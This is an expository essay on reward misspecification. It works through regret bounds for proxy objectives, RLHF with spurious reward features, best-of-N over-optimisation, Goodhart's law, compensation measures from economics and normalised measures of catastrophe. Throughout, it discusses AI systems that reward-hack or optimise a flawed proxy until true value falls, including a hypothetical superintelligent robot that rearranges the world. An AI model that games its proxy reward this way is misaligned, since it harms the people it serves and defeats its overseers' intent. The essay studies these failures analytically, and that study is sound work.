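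Buckman and colleagues show that the bound is tight with two options worth 0 and 1, both of which the proxy scores at 1. The right-hand side equals 1, and so does the shortfall if the system settles the tie in favour of the worthless option. (Their printed proof settles it the other way, which would give a shortfall of 0.)

For the recommender, the formula gives the exact shortfall. If no attribute can fall below zero, revenue plus engagement never exceeds true utility, so the maximum is zero. The minimum is 20 − 14.14, so the shortfall is 5.86. The uniform bound is looser. The two omitted attributes contribute between 0 and 14.14 to true utility, and adding 7.07 to the proxy centres the error without changing any choice. This makes e 7.07 and the bound 2e, or 14.14.

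Buckman and colleagues apply their result to systems that learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. A system that uses its value estimates without adjustment has a guarantee only if the data are enough to estimate the value of every policy accurately, including the bad ones. A pessimistic system subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty. With the full penalty, the maximum disappears from the guarantee and the uncertainty in the minimum counts double, so good data on one good policy are enough. Buckman and colleagues argue that, without the penalty, real tasks come close to the worst case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data cover few policies of either kind. In 2020, however, they knew of no sound way to compute the required uncertainty for a neural network.

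### Omitted attributes and the size of the error

A limit of 2e is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, under which true utility can fall to any level, because for their kind of proxy e is large enough to allow such a fall.

The bound on the shortfall is almost exact in the exponential example from the previous section, U = −exp(−x) − exp(−y) with x + y ≤ 0, if neither attribute can fall below −10. Maximising x leads to the same state as maximising −exp(−x), which differs from U by exp(−y). That difference runs from 0.00005 when y is 10 to 22,026.47 when y is −10. After centring, e is about 11,013 and the bound is 22,026.47, compared with an actual shortfall of 22,024.47.

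Lowering the floor by one unit multiplies e by about 2.7. In any single problem e may be finite, but no single finite e covers the theorem's whole family of problems, whose floors get lower and lower. The three-bracket argument also implies that a shortfall of L can occur only if the proxy is wrong by at least L/2 somewhere. A theorem that yields unlimited losses therefore also requires unlimited errors in the proxy.

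A proxy can leave something out and still have only a small shortfall. If well-being contributes between 0 and 10 to true utility, a proxy that includes everything else can't fall short by more than 10. In the recommender example, the shortfall is 2.68.

### When the error is small only on average

Developers can't check a learned reward in every possible case, so they check it on a sample and report the average error. This is much weaker than knowing that the error is at most e everywhere. Suppose the average error is δ and every option has a probability of at least p in the sample's distribution. No single error can exceed δ/p, since a larger one would push the average above δ. The regret is then at most 2δ/p. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but the rarer the least likely option is, the lower the average error must be.

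Suppose a question has 10,000 possible answers, all equally common in the data, and the best one is worth 1. The proxy scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores at 2. The average error is only 0.0002, but a system that maximises the proxy always gives the worthless answer. An average error of 0.000005, forty times lower, would be enough on its own to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. A language model can write far more than 10,000 answers, and most of them never appear in any training set.

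In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train a language model to score highly on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer truly is and s is a spurious feature. It gives an example with two possible answers in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

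For example, if α is 0.4, an acceptable answer without the spurious feature scores 0.4, and an unacceptable answer with it scores 0.6. If the feature mostly accompanied acceptable answers in the training data, the reward would have predicted acceptance well. Suppose the base policy gives each of these two answers half the time, and training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/0.1) before rescaling. The share of acceptable answers then drops from 50 to 12 per cent, which is a loss against the base policy as well as a shortfall from the optimum.

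Selecting harder for the proxy makes its rare, large errors more important. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for this method that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error. In its experiments with a weak reward model, best-of-N could over-optimise, and softening the selection rule helped prevent this.

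The damage the errors do depends on how often extreme ones occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses this in connection with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, pushing the proxy higher first stops improving the true outcome and then makes it worse. The average error on ordinary cases can be the same in all these situations, so it doesn't show which one applies.

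A pessimistic system can have a guarantee without full data coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the regret of a policy chosen to maximise estimated reward minus a penalty, where the penalty is larger for policies the data cover less well. The chosen policy's penalised score is at least as high as the best policy's, so the final bound depends only on the error and coverage at the best policy, and poor coverage of bad policies doesn't matter. The data must still contain enough of what the best policy would do, but developers most want help from AI on tasks where nobody has yet shown them what that is.

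### Learning the reward while the system runs

A system that keeps asking people for feedback can correct its proxy as it goes. Researchers then add up the regret over all T rounds and want the total to grow more slowly than T. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty proxy with people's comparisons and obtains a total regret of order √T, so the average per round tends to zero and halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

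*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which total regret stays below a fixed number however long the system runs. The possible rewards must lie between −B and B for every answer that a reference model can give. Training with strength η then keeps the probability of each answer within a factor of exp(2ηB) of its probability under the reference model. With η and B both equal to 1, this factor is about 7.4, so no answer that the reference model can give becomes too rare for people to compare. The conditions also require that if a reward function leads to a worse policy, that policy is worse by at least some fixed amount. Enough comparisons therefore eliminate every reward function that would cause regret. The guarantee does not cover answers that the reference model would never give.

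These totals measure regret against the reward that people's choices are assumed to express. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen if that assumption is wrong. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes this means for an end will cook more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

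Their example has three states. A system waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, until it gets the chance to leave. It must then pass through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, to reach the goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state forever. Suppose M is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 at each step. The best policy always continues to the goal. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or 0.186 per step. The worst policy stays in the intermediate state and receives −1 per step.

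Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1 in the intermediate state. By the proxy, staying there averages 1 per step and cycling averages 21/102, or 0.206, so the system stays and gets the lowest possible true average, −1. The error of 2 is only a tenth of the reward at the goal, but it is large compared with the range of true averages across all policies, which runs from −1 to 0.186. The regret is 1.186, within the limit of 2e = 4.

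People's choices alone can produce this error. Someone who prefers the intermediate state because it leads to the goal will choose it over the common state, and a standard reward model will record the intermediate state as rewarding. With the numbers above, a proxy made of 94 per cent true reward and 6 per cent anticipated future reward leaves the system close to the point of switching, and slightly more anticipated reward makes it stay in the intermediate state for good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also consider unlimited data that compare single steps. The reward model then reproduces people's choices exactly but still learns anticipated reward instead of reward, and the system that maximises it earns −1, which gives the highest possible regret. Their environment combines a valuable state that the system can seldom revisit with a poor but promising state in which it can remain, and they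 don't claim that every environment is like this.

### How the optimum moves with capability

The recommender's budget has so far been fixed at 100. Let the budget now be R, which is larger for a more capable system or a richer platform. The optimum divides the budget equally among the four attributes, so each equals √R/2 and true utility is 2√R. Optimizing a proxy of revenue plus engagement sets each of those two attributes to √(R/2), for a true utility of √(2R). The shortfall is (2 − √2)√R, or about 0.586√R.

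| Budget R | Optimum | Outcome under the proxy | Against a start worth 16 | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 14.14 | loss of 1.86 | 5.86 |
| 128 | 22.63 | 16 | no change | 6.63 |
| 400 | 40 | 28.28 | gain of 12.28 | 11.72 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 141.42 | gain of 125.42 | 58.58 |

With a budget above 128, the flawed proxy leaves people better off than they were at the start, and both the gain and the shortfall then grow without limit. If "arbitrarily costly" means unlimited regret, the last row is ten times worse than the first, even though true utility is also ten times higher. Dividing the regret by the range from the worst outcome to the best would remove this effect, because the system misses 29 per cent of that range in every row.

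The table assumes that the larger budget would have been available anyway. If the system creates that budget, for example by making the platform far more efficient, then the best outcome people could have reached without the system was still 20. Against that optimum, an outcome of 141.42 has a shortfall of −121.42. Regret is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if the feasible set contains the actual outcome. Anyone measuring the shortfall therefore has to specify which date's feasible set defines the optimum. This choice matters most for claims about the far future, which compare outcomes with the best future feasible under technology that nobody has yet built.

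More resources don't always turn a loss into a gain. In the exponential example with y limited to −5 or above, optimizing the proxy gives a true utility of −148.42. Relaxing the constraint from x + y ≤ 0 to x + y ≤ 10 raises the optimum from −2 to −0.013, but it improves the outcome under the proxy by less than 0.01. The system puts all the new resources into x, raising it from 5 to 15, where they add almost nothing. True utility remains about 146 below its value at a starting point of (0, 0).

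The difference lies in the utility functions. The recommender's true utility is a plain sum, so enough revenue and engagement can replace any amount of diversity and well-being. At R = 10,000 the platform has 70.71 each of revenue and engagement, while diversity and well-being have fallen from 7 each to 0. The gain of 125 depends entirely on using a plain sum, so anyone who doubts that the community is better off has reason to question that choice.

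### Whether forgone value is a loss

Critics of regret as a measure of danger can point to the last row of the table, where people are far better off than before but the shortfall is at its highest. If falling short of the best outcome counted as harm, almost everything anyone does would be harmful, including most medical treatment and nearly all public policy. A high optimum can also produce large regret as easily as a bad outcome can, and most people would call only the bad outcome dangerous.

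Marklund and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at or below contemporary value, and somewhat above the value that a capable agent would produce by optimising a reward function unrelated to what people want. They illustrate the gap between these levels with two robots. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world until it looked nothing like the present one. Their definition doesn't depend on the optimum, so a system that achieves a tenth of the possible value is not catastrophic if that is still more than people had before. A theorem about regret therefore can't establish catastrophe without a further premise about the starting state.

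Forgone value is still a real loss to whoever goes without it. At R = 10,000, a proxy that also includes diversity would produce 173.21, which is 31.79 more than the proxy with two attributes. If the platform had switched from the better proxy to the two-attribute one, people would call the change a loss of 31.79. Users end up in the same state whether the platform drops the better proxy or never adopts it. Similarly, if a doctor stays with the weaker of Strzalecki's two drugs, an extra 10 per cent of patients die, whether or not anyone calls the choice harmful.

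Proposals for safer systems also have to account for the shortfall from the best achievable outcome. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point often lowers the true reward. It proposed a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this decline, and it bounded the remaining regret. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law, for agents whose policies stay close to uninformed ones. However little information the designer supplies about the true reward, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better than contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The researchers also accept that holding a system back limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing risk without this loss as an important open problem. An evaluator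 who measured only losses from the starting point could not distinguish a system held back just enough from one held back far too much.

The dispute depends on whether anyone could have chosen the better outcome, because forgone value counts against a decision only if the alternative was open to the person who decided. The recommender's designer could not readily measure well-being, so the optimum of 200 was never available, though the proxy worth 173.21 may have been. The relevant shortfall for judging the designer's decision is therefore 31.79, minus the cost of measuring diversity. The remaining 26.79 is the value of learning to measure well-being, and is more useful for deciding where to direct research than for identifying anyone's mistake.

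A modest shortfall can become serious if it persists. If the platform notices that diversity matters, it can change the proxy next month and lose only what it missed until then. If nobody can correct the system, or if the system has used up resources that the better outcome needed, the gap of 31.79 recurs every month and totals about 381 after a year, three times the monthly gain over the old ranking.

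## Measuring the loss by the compensation it would take

Compensation is easy to calculate for the recommender because its true utility is a simple sum. If people can't readily replace what they lost, compensating them can take a very large amount of something else, even when utility has fallen only a little.

### Two amounts for one loss

Suppose a system maximises the amount of a good A and ignores another good, K. People start with 10 units of each, and K then falls to a lower level, K₁. The compensating variation, counted in A, is the m that restores their old utility:

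U(10 + m, K₁) = U(10, 10).

The equivalent variation is the amount e of A whose removal, with K still at 10, would hurt people as much as the fall in K does:

U(10 − e, 10) = U(10, K₁).

A researcher can ask people about both amounts. Their willingness to accept, m, is the least they would accept in return for the loss of K, and their willingness to pay, e, is the most they would pay to prevent it. For a gain, the pairing is reversed. The compensating variation is what people would pay for the improvement, and the equivalent variation is what they would accept to go without it. Karney and Malik (2024), in *The WTP-WTA Gap for Public Goods*, start from increases in public goods such as roads and clean water, so they equate the compensating variation with willingness to pay. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check whether they refer to gains or losses.

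To find m for a loss:

1. Choose the numeraire. Here it is A.
2. Compute true utility in the starting state.
3. Hold the damaged attribute at its new level, and start the numeraire from wherever the system left it.
4. Raise the numeraire until true utility is back at its starting value. The increase is m. If utility levels off before it gets there, no amount of the numeraire is enough.

### A good that A cannot replace

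Let U = 1/(1/A + 1/K). The starting state A = K = 10 has utility 5. If K falls to K₁, restoring a utility of 5 requires raising A from 10 to 10 + m, where 1/(10 + m) = 1/5 − 1/K₁. This gives m = 5(10 − K₁)/(K₁ − 5), as long as K₁ is above 5.

| New level of K | Utility with A at 10 | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.74 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.44 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 20 | 4 |
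| 5.5 | 3.55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 5.1 | 3.38 | 245 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3.33 | no amount is enough | 5 |
| 4 | 2.86 | no amount is enough | 6 |

However large A becomes, 1/A stays above zero, so utility stays below K. Once K is 5 or lower, people can't get back to a utility of 5. Utility changes smoothly as K passes this point. It falls by only 0.04 between K = 5.1 and K = 5, while the compensation needed rises from 245 units to infinity.

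The equivalent variation doesn't reflect how much A it would take to make up for the lost K. The formula treats A and K alike, so (10, 5) is exactly as good as (5, 10), and the same holds for any utility function that treats the two goods alike. If people regard the goods as perfect substitutes, with U = A + K, it takes 5 units of A to make up for a fall in K from 10 to 5. With U = √(AK) it takes 10 units, and with the function in the table no amount is enough. The equivalent variation is 5 in all three cases.

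A system that maximises A will normally have raised A while K was falling, so people have already received some compensation. If K ends at 5.5 and A at 55, they are exactly as well off as at the start. If A ends at 100 instead, they have gained, and m is −45. If K ends at 5, no increase in A can make them as well off as they were at the start.

### Beyond compensation is not the same as very bad

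Suppose one system leaves people at (1,000, 5) and another leaves them at (10, 5.5). The utilities are 4.98 and 3.55, and the first is only about 0.02 below people's starting point. But no amount of A makes up for that loss of 0.02, whereas 45 units of A make up for the loss of 1.45 in the second outcome. Compensating variation therefore ranks the second system above the first, even though people prefer the first outcome.

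Equivalent variation ranks them correctly. Moving from the starting state to (1,000, 5) is as bad as losing 0.1 units of A at the start, and moving to (10, 5.5) is as bad as losing 4.5. Every equivalent variation is a loss of A from the same starting state, with K at 10, so a larger one always means a worse outcome. Each compensating variation is measured at a different level of K, and an extra unit of A is worth less when K is scarce.

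Someone choosing between systems should therefore compare their equivalent variations. The compensating variation is the right figure for someone who has to repair the damage in units of A, or who wants to know whether that is possible. We can't infer how much worse off people are from a claim that their loss is "beyond compensation".

### How far the two amounts can differ

Weber (2003) proves that willingness to pay always lies between zero and a person's income, while willingness to accept has no upper limit.

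Standard economic theory usually explains a large gap with a result from *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991). According to the summary in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2000), the gap depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income, divided by the elasticity of substitution between that good and everything else. The elasticity measures how readily people replace one good with another when their relative price changes. It is infinite for A + K, 1 for √(AK) and 0.5 for the function in the table. Losing a good with few substitutes may be irreparable even if gaining more of it would be only moderately valuable.

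Amiran and Hagen (2003), in *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept*, a comment on Hanemann's article, add that the gap can be infinite even when the elasticity of substitution is above zero. This can happen when an indifference curve, which joins all the combinations of goods that a person likes equally, levels off, so that beyond some point no amount of market goods can make up for losing more of the public good. In the two-good example, the curve through (10, 10) levels off in this way, with K approaching 5 as A grows but never reaching it. An elasticity describes trade-offs around a single point, so a modest elasticity measured near the starting state can't rule out a limit further along the curve.

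The form of the utility function can also determine the compensation measures in advance. Karney and Malik assume that multiplying the public good by t multiplies an underlying utility function by t^θ, and that multiplying all private goods by t multiplies it by t^η. They prove that multiplying the public good by t then multiplies the spending needed to keep utility constant by t^(−θ/η). If the public good falls to a fraction t of its old level, and r = θ/η, it follows that the compensating variation is income times (t^(−r) − 1) and the equivalent variation is income times (1 − t^r). With an income of 10 and r = 1, halving the public good gives 10 and 5, the same figures as the utility function √(AK). With r = 2 it gives 30 and 7.5.

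The compensating variation is t^(−r) times the equivalent variation. It is large for a large loss but finite unless the public good disappears entirely. An analyst who fits a function of this kind therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that a finite amount of compensation could make up for any loss short of that.

One survey suggests that this assumption is often wrong. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* estimates preferences between market goods and forest services for almost 1,500 people, and finds a median elasticity of about 0.4. If the elasticity were 0.4 at every point and people gave both goods equal weight, no quantity of market goods would make up for losing 37 per cent of the forest services. If the forest services had only a tenth of the total weight, the same would be true of losing 78 per cent. Applying the trade-offs people made in the survey experiment to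 losses this large is an extrapolation, though.

### What people ask for and what they offer

In a typical experiment, researchers give some participants a coffee mug and ask how much they would sell it for. They ask others, who have no mug, how much they would pay for one. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, cites the best-known result, from Kahneman and colleagues in 1990, in which the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median buyer offered $2.87.

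Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates and hunting licences to the siting of nuclear waste. On average, willingness to accept was about seven times willingness to pay. The ratio was highest for public and non-market goods, including health and safety, lower for ordinary private goods, and lowest for lotteries and other forms of money. In a later meta-analysis, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) found an average ratio of 3.28, and 6.23 for environmental goods. Pooled estimates for health care alone are lower, between about 1.6 and 1.9.

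The ordering of the goods fits Hanemann's explanation, since a clean environment has fewer substitutes than a mug. Horowitz and McConnell argue that the size of the gap doesn't fit. Their test relies on a relationship that Robert Sugden, an economist, derived. Suppose someone with income y accepts a sum W to go without a good. She now has y + W and is exactly as well off as before. The most she would pay to get the good back is W, because paying it returns her to where she began. So her willingness to pay has risen from its old value to W while her income has also risen by W. The share of the extra income that she would spend on the good is therefore

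1 − (willingness to pay ÷ willingness to accept).

If willingness to accept is 3 times willingness to pay, the implied share of extra income spent on the good is 0.67, so someone who won $100 in a lottery would want to spend $67 of it on mugs. At the average ratio of 7, the share is 0.86. Horowitz and McConnell also convert the ratios into income elasticities, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by one per cent. The ratios imply an average elasticity of 123, whereas the highest values that other studies have measured directly are about 1. They conclude that a lack of substitutes does not adequately explain gaps this large.

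The same test gives a consistent answer in the two-good example. When K falls to 6, people with 10 units of A would give up 4 to prevent it and would accept 20 as compensation, so the formula gives a share of 0.8. People with 30 units would give up 20 to restore K, which is 16 more for 20 more units of A and matches that share. At (1,000, 5), people would give up 990 of their 1,000 units to have K back at 10. If money really cannot compensate for a loss, people who become much richer after it should be willing to spend nearly all of their new wealth on undoing it. A high asking price alone could have other causes, so a researcher can look for this pattern.

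Psychology and experimental procedure also contribute to the gap between what people would accept and what they would pay. The most common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. But in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults with real money at stake and found the gap, but little connection between it and loss aversion. Charles-Cadogan reports a theory in which people unsure of their own trade-offs name cautious prices. If that is right, asking prices partly reflect uncertainty and overstate the loss.

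Experience with trading can reduce the gap. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that buyers' and sellers' prices converged for candy bars and mugs, but that the gap persisted for a reduction in health risk, even after repeated rounds of trading and full information about the risk. In 2005, Plott and Zeiler found no gap for mugs when they designed the procedure to remove misunderstandings. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the “Endowment Effect”*, replied that unpublished data from that study showed a significant and persistent gap.

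If a platform asks its users what payment would make up for a less diverse feed, the answers will probably come to several times what the same users would pay to keep the old one. The platform should report both figures. If users are entitled to the old feed, the platform has to buy their consent, so it should base its decision on the payment they would accept (their willingness to accept). Otherwise, it should use what they would pay to keep the old feed.

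### What the amount leaves open

Relabelling utility changes neither m nor e, but the compensation needed still depends on which good is used, whether anyone can supply it, and who gets it.

When K falls from 10 to 5, no amount of A makes up for the loss if people cannot buy K back. If they can buy it back at a price of 4 units of A each, 15 extra units of A are enough. They then have 25 units of A, spend 10 of them on 2.5 units of K, and end at (15, 7.5), which is worth exactly 5. At a price of 100 they would need 95 extra units, and at 10,000 they would need 995.

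Money is often a better numeraire than any single good because people can spend it on whatever best replaces what they lost. Karney and Malik mention households that buy water filters when the municipal supply is poor. A platform's users can't buy back a community that has broken up, so money helps them only as far as the other things they buy can replace it. Anyone who reports that no compensation is possible should therefore specify the good in which compensation was measured and whether the lost attribute was for sale.

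The calculation also ignores whether the compensation could be produced. Suppose resources limit A + K to 20, so that the starting state uses all of them. If K falls to 6, A can rise to 14 at most, giving a utility of 4.2. People need 20 extra units of A, but only 4 are available. Compensating them would require total resources of 36, and if K fell to 5.1 it would require about 260, thirteen times the original amount. Producing the extra A may also use up more K, which would add to the damage. An evaluator should compare m with the amount of extra A that someone could deliver while K stays at its reduced level.

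When compensation is added up over many people, a change can count as an improvement even though most of them end up worse off. Suppose a platform's owners gain 3,000 units of A and each of its 100 users sees K fall from 10 to 6. The users need 20 units each, or 2,000 in all, so the owners could compensate everyone and keep 1,000. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, even if the owners compensate nobody and every user is left at 3.75 instead of 5. The total also becomes infinite if no amount of A would compensate one user, however little the other 99 need. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* finds that people differ substantially in how readily they accept substitutes, so an average can hide such users.

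People who have least also need the least compensation. A person with 2 units of A and 10 of K has a utility of 1.67. If K falls to 5, half a unit of A is enough to restore it. For a person who starts with 10 units of A and the same K, no amount of extra A is enough. The poorer person is short of A, so a little more of it helps her a great deal. An operator who tried to minimise total compensation would therefore steer the losses towards the poorest users.

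## Putting a loss on a scale

Unlike the compensating variation, the loss against the start and the shortfall from the optimum are differences between utilities, so renumbering utility can change them. How much they can change depends on what the utility numbers have to represent.

### Which statements survive a new utility function

Economists call a utility function ordinal if it only has to rank outcomes that are certain to happen. Any increasing transformation of it gives the same ranking. For example, the recommender's utility is 14.14 for the proxy's outcome, 16 for the starting state (1, 1, 7, 7) and 20 for the optimum. Squaring these utilities gives 200, 256 and 400. The order is the same, but the loss against the start rises from 1.86 to 56, and the shortfall from the optimum rises from 5.86 to 200.

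People's choices between gambles also narrow down the numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, some utility function always has a higher expected value for the gamble she prefers. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not run in a circle. If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble that yields either A or C must be exactly as good as B. And if she prefers A to B, she must still prefer A after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Economists call such a utility function cardinal. The only changes that keep its expected values in line with her preferences are positive affine ones, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant.

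Squaring utilities is not an affine change, and it can reverse a choice. Suppose the platform can stay at the starting state or take a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the optimum and a 70 per cent chance of the proxy's outcome. The gamble's expected utility is 15.90, which is below the starting state's 16, so staying is better. With squared utilities, the gamble's expected value is 260 and the starting state's is 256, so the gamble ranks higher.

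Gambles have this effect because they fix the relative distances between utilities. The starting state is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the optimum with probability p and the proxy's outcome otherwise, where

p = (16 − 14.14)/(20 − 14.14) = 0.317.

Every function that correctly represents these choices must give the same p. Once we choose numbers for the optimum and the proxy's outcome, p determines the number for the starting state, and similar gambles determine the rest. Two correct functions can therefore differ only in their zero and their unit. The loss against the start divided by the shortfall equals p, so this ratio describes people's preferences, whereas 1.86 and 5.86 individually depend on the choice of unit.

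| Statement about the recommender | Relabellings that leave it true |
|---|---|
| The outcome is worse than the starting state | any increasing relabelling |
| 1.86 more units of ad revenue would make up for the loss | any increasing relabelling |
| The loss against the start is 32 per cent of the shortfall | a new zero and a new unit |
| A proxy with revenue alone has 1.71 times the shortfall of one with revenue and engagement | a new zero and a new unit |
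| The shortfall is 5.86 | a new zero only |
| The outcome has 71 per cent of the optimum's utility | a new unit only |

Regret in machine learning already relies on more than a ranking of outcomes, because researchers average it over chance events and add up rewards over time. Adding up monthly utilities has the same problem as averaging over gambles. Squaring each month's utility before adding moves the point at which the recommender's running total falls below the old ranking's from the fifth further month in the last state to the sixth.

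The percentage in the last row of the table is the least stable of these figures. Adding 100 to every utility turned 71 per cent into 95 per cent. Subtracting 14 turns it into 2 per cent, because the outcome is then worth 0.14 and the optimum 6. Subtracting 16, so that the starting state is worth zero, turns it into minus 46 per cent. Adding (20r − 14.14)/(1 − r) to every utility produces any chosen share r below 1. For example, adding 566 gives 99 per cent. A percentage of the optimum is informative only if there is a reason to treat a particular state as worth zero. In the recommender example, that state is the one in which all four attributes are zero, and the users' preferences give no reason to choose it over any other.

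### A loss that is unlimited on one scale and tiny on another

In the exponential example, U = −exp(−x) − exp(−y) with x + y ≤ 0, the loss grew without limit as the floor on y fell. Now let W = exp(U). W rises whenever U rises, so it ranks all sure outcomes in the same order. At the optimum, (0, 0), U is −2 and W is about 0.135. Since W is always positive, no loss measured in W can exceed that value.

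| Floor of y | Loss from (0, 0) in U | Loss from (0, 0) in W |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.09 | 0.090 |
| −5 | 146.42 | 0.135 |
| −10 | 22,024.47 | 0.135 |

The change of function also decides whether Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies. The theorem requires the set of states with x + y ≤ 0 and W of at least u to be compact for every number u, including numbers that no state reaches. W is always above 0, so when u is 0 or lower, the set contains every state with x + y ≤ 0. That set is not compact, because x and y can be arbitrarily low. The condition also fails for any other utility function with a lower limit, and a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine whether utility has one.

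Stating the theorem in terms of states instead of numbers avoids this problem. Suppose that, for every state s the constraint allows, the allowed states at least as good as s form a compact set. Then for any such s, any proxy and any unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor guarantees that the system ends up in states worse than s, or keeps returning to them if the proxy never settles. The original proof works unchanged with u = U(s), and the result holds for both U and W. With s = (−3, −3), for example, a floor of −3.7 is low enough. So the part of "arbitrarily costly" that holds under every relabelling is that, for any chosen state, the outcome can be worse.

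How much worse depends on how people feel about risk. Suppose they are at (−1, −1), and switching on a system will take them to (10, −10) with probability p and otherwise to the optimum. If U correctly represents their choices between gambles, they should switch it on only if p is below about 1 in 6,400. If W does so, they should switch it on even when p is as high as 96 per cent. Lowering the floor further pushes the acceptable risk towards zero under U but leaves it at about 97 per cent under W. So anyone who claims, as advice about risk, that a wrong objective can cause an unlimited loss is claiming that people would accept hardly any chance of the worst outcomes in exchange for an ordinary gain.

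### Two anchors fix the scale

A single reference outcome shows only whether a system did better or worse than that outcome. *Correlated Proxies*, for instance, counts a system as reward hacking if it beats the base policy on the proxy but falls below it in true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that this treats a system just below the base policy like one far below it. Measuring a degree requires a second reference outcome, because the distance between the two provides the unit. If the anchors are "high" and "low", the position of an outcome s is

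(U(high) − U(s)) / (U(high) − U(low)).

Adding a constant to the utility function leaves each difference unchanged, and a multiplier cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The ratio is therefore the same for every correct cardinal utility function, but it changes with the anchors.

Researchers use several pairs of reference points to set the scale. For agents that play computer games, Mnih and colleagues (2015) set 0 at the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 at the score of a human player. For learned reward functions, Fluri and colleagues (2025) use normalised regret, the shortfall from the best policy divided by the difference between the best and worst policies.

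The recommender's normalised regret depends on how bad the worst state is. If no attribute can be negative, the worst state is worth 0 and the normalised regret is 5.86/20, or 29 per cent. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint on the sum of squares, without floors, the worst state is worth −20 and the normalised regret is 15 per cent. If every attribute could fall to −20 without using any of the budget, the worst state would be worth −80 and the normalised regret would be 6 per cent. In all three cases the system ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) and the people it serves are equally well off.

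Each of these percentages is the chance of the bad outcome in a gamble that people consider exactly as good as the proxy's outcome. If the bad outcome is worth 0, the gamble has a 29 per cent chance of it and a 71 per cent chance of the optimum. If the bad outcome is worth −80, its chance falls to 6 per cent. Normalised regret is therefore meaningful, but it may be low because the worst case is terrible rather than because the system is good.

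Cross and colleagues also normalise by the worst and the best, but in two ways. In their model with finitely many states, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, and no state has to reach either. They do this to compare a person's value function directly with an AI system's. In their model with continuous states, every value function must reach 0 in some state and 1 in another.

Their example of a railway junction shows how much the choice matters. An AI system sets two switches for two approaching trains. People rate the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A system that rates the crash at 1 will cause it, even if it agrees with people about the other three states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state at 1, a value function that leads to the worst possible result can pass a test exactly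 when the test tolerates disagreement about at least one state. At the junction, that is a tolerance of at least 25 per cent.

Now suppose the top anchor is the best state the junction allows instead of the best imaginable one. The human values become 1, 0.78, 0.44 and 0. A disastrous system must misjudge two states, the crash and the state with both trains going straight, because it can't rate the crash above a state that it also rates at 1. By another of Cross and colleagues' theorems, such a system can pass the test only if the test tolerates disagreement about 50 per cent of the states. Only the scale has changed, so a claim that a proxy agrees with human values "in all but 25 per cent of cases" is incomplete without its anchors, as is a percentage of the optimum.

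The two papers also use the letter η in opposite ways. Cross and colleagues call a value function η-catastrophic if optimising it without limit brings expected human value down to η or below, whatever the method. The shortfall is then at least the highest human value minus η, so a smaller η means a worse outcome. (They call this difference the maximum regret, but it is the minimum, because η is an upper limit on the resulting human value.) For Marklund and colleagues, a larger η means a worse outcome.

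### From baseline value to orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues reject both the optimum and the worst case as anchors for measuring catastrophe. An outcome that falls short of the optimum may still leave people better off than before. The worst case represents an agent that knows what people want and works against it, whereas researchers mostly worry about an agent that pursues a different goal and causes harm as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues compare this harm to that of people cutting down a rainforest, which is a disaster for the animals but far less bad than torturing them on purpose.

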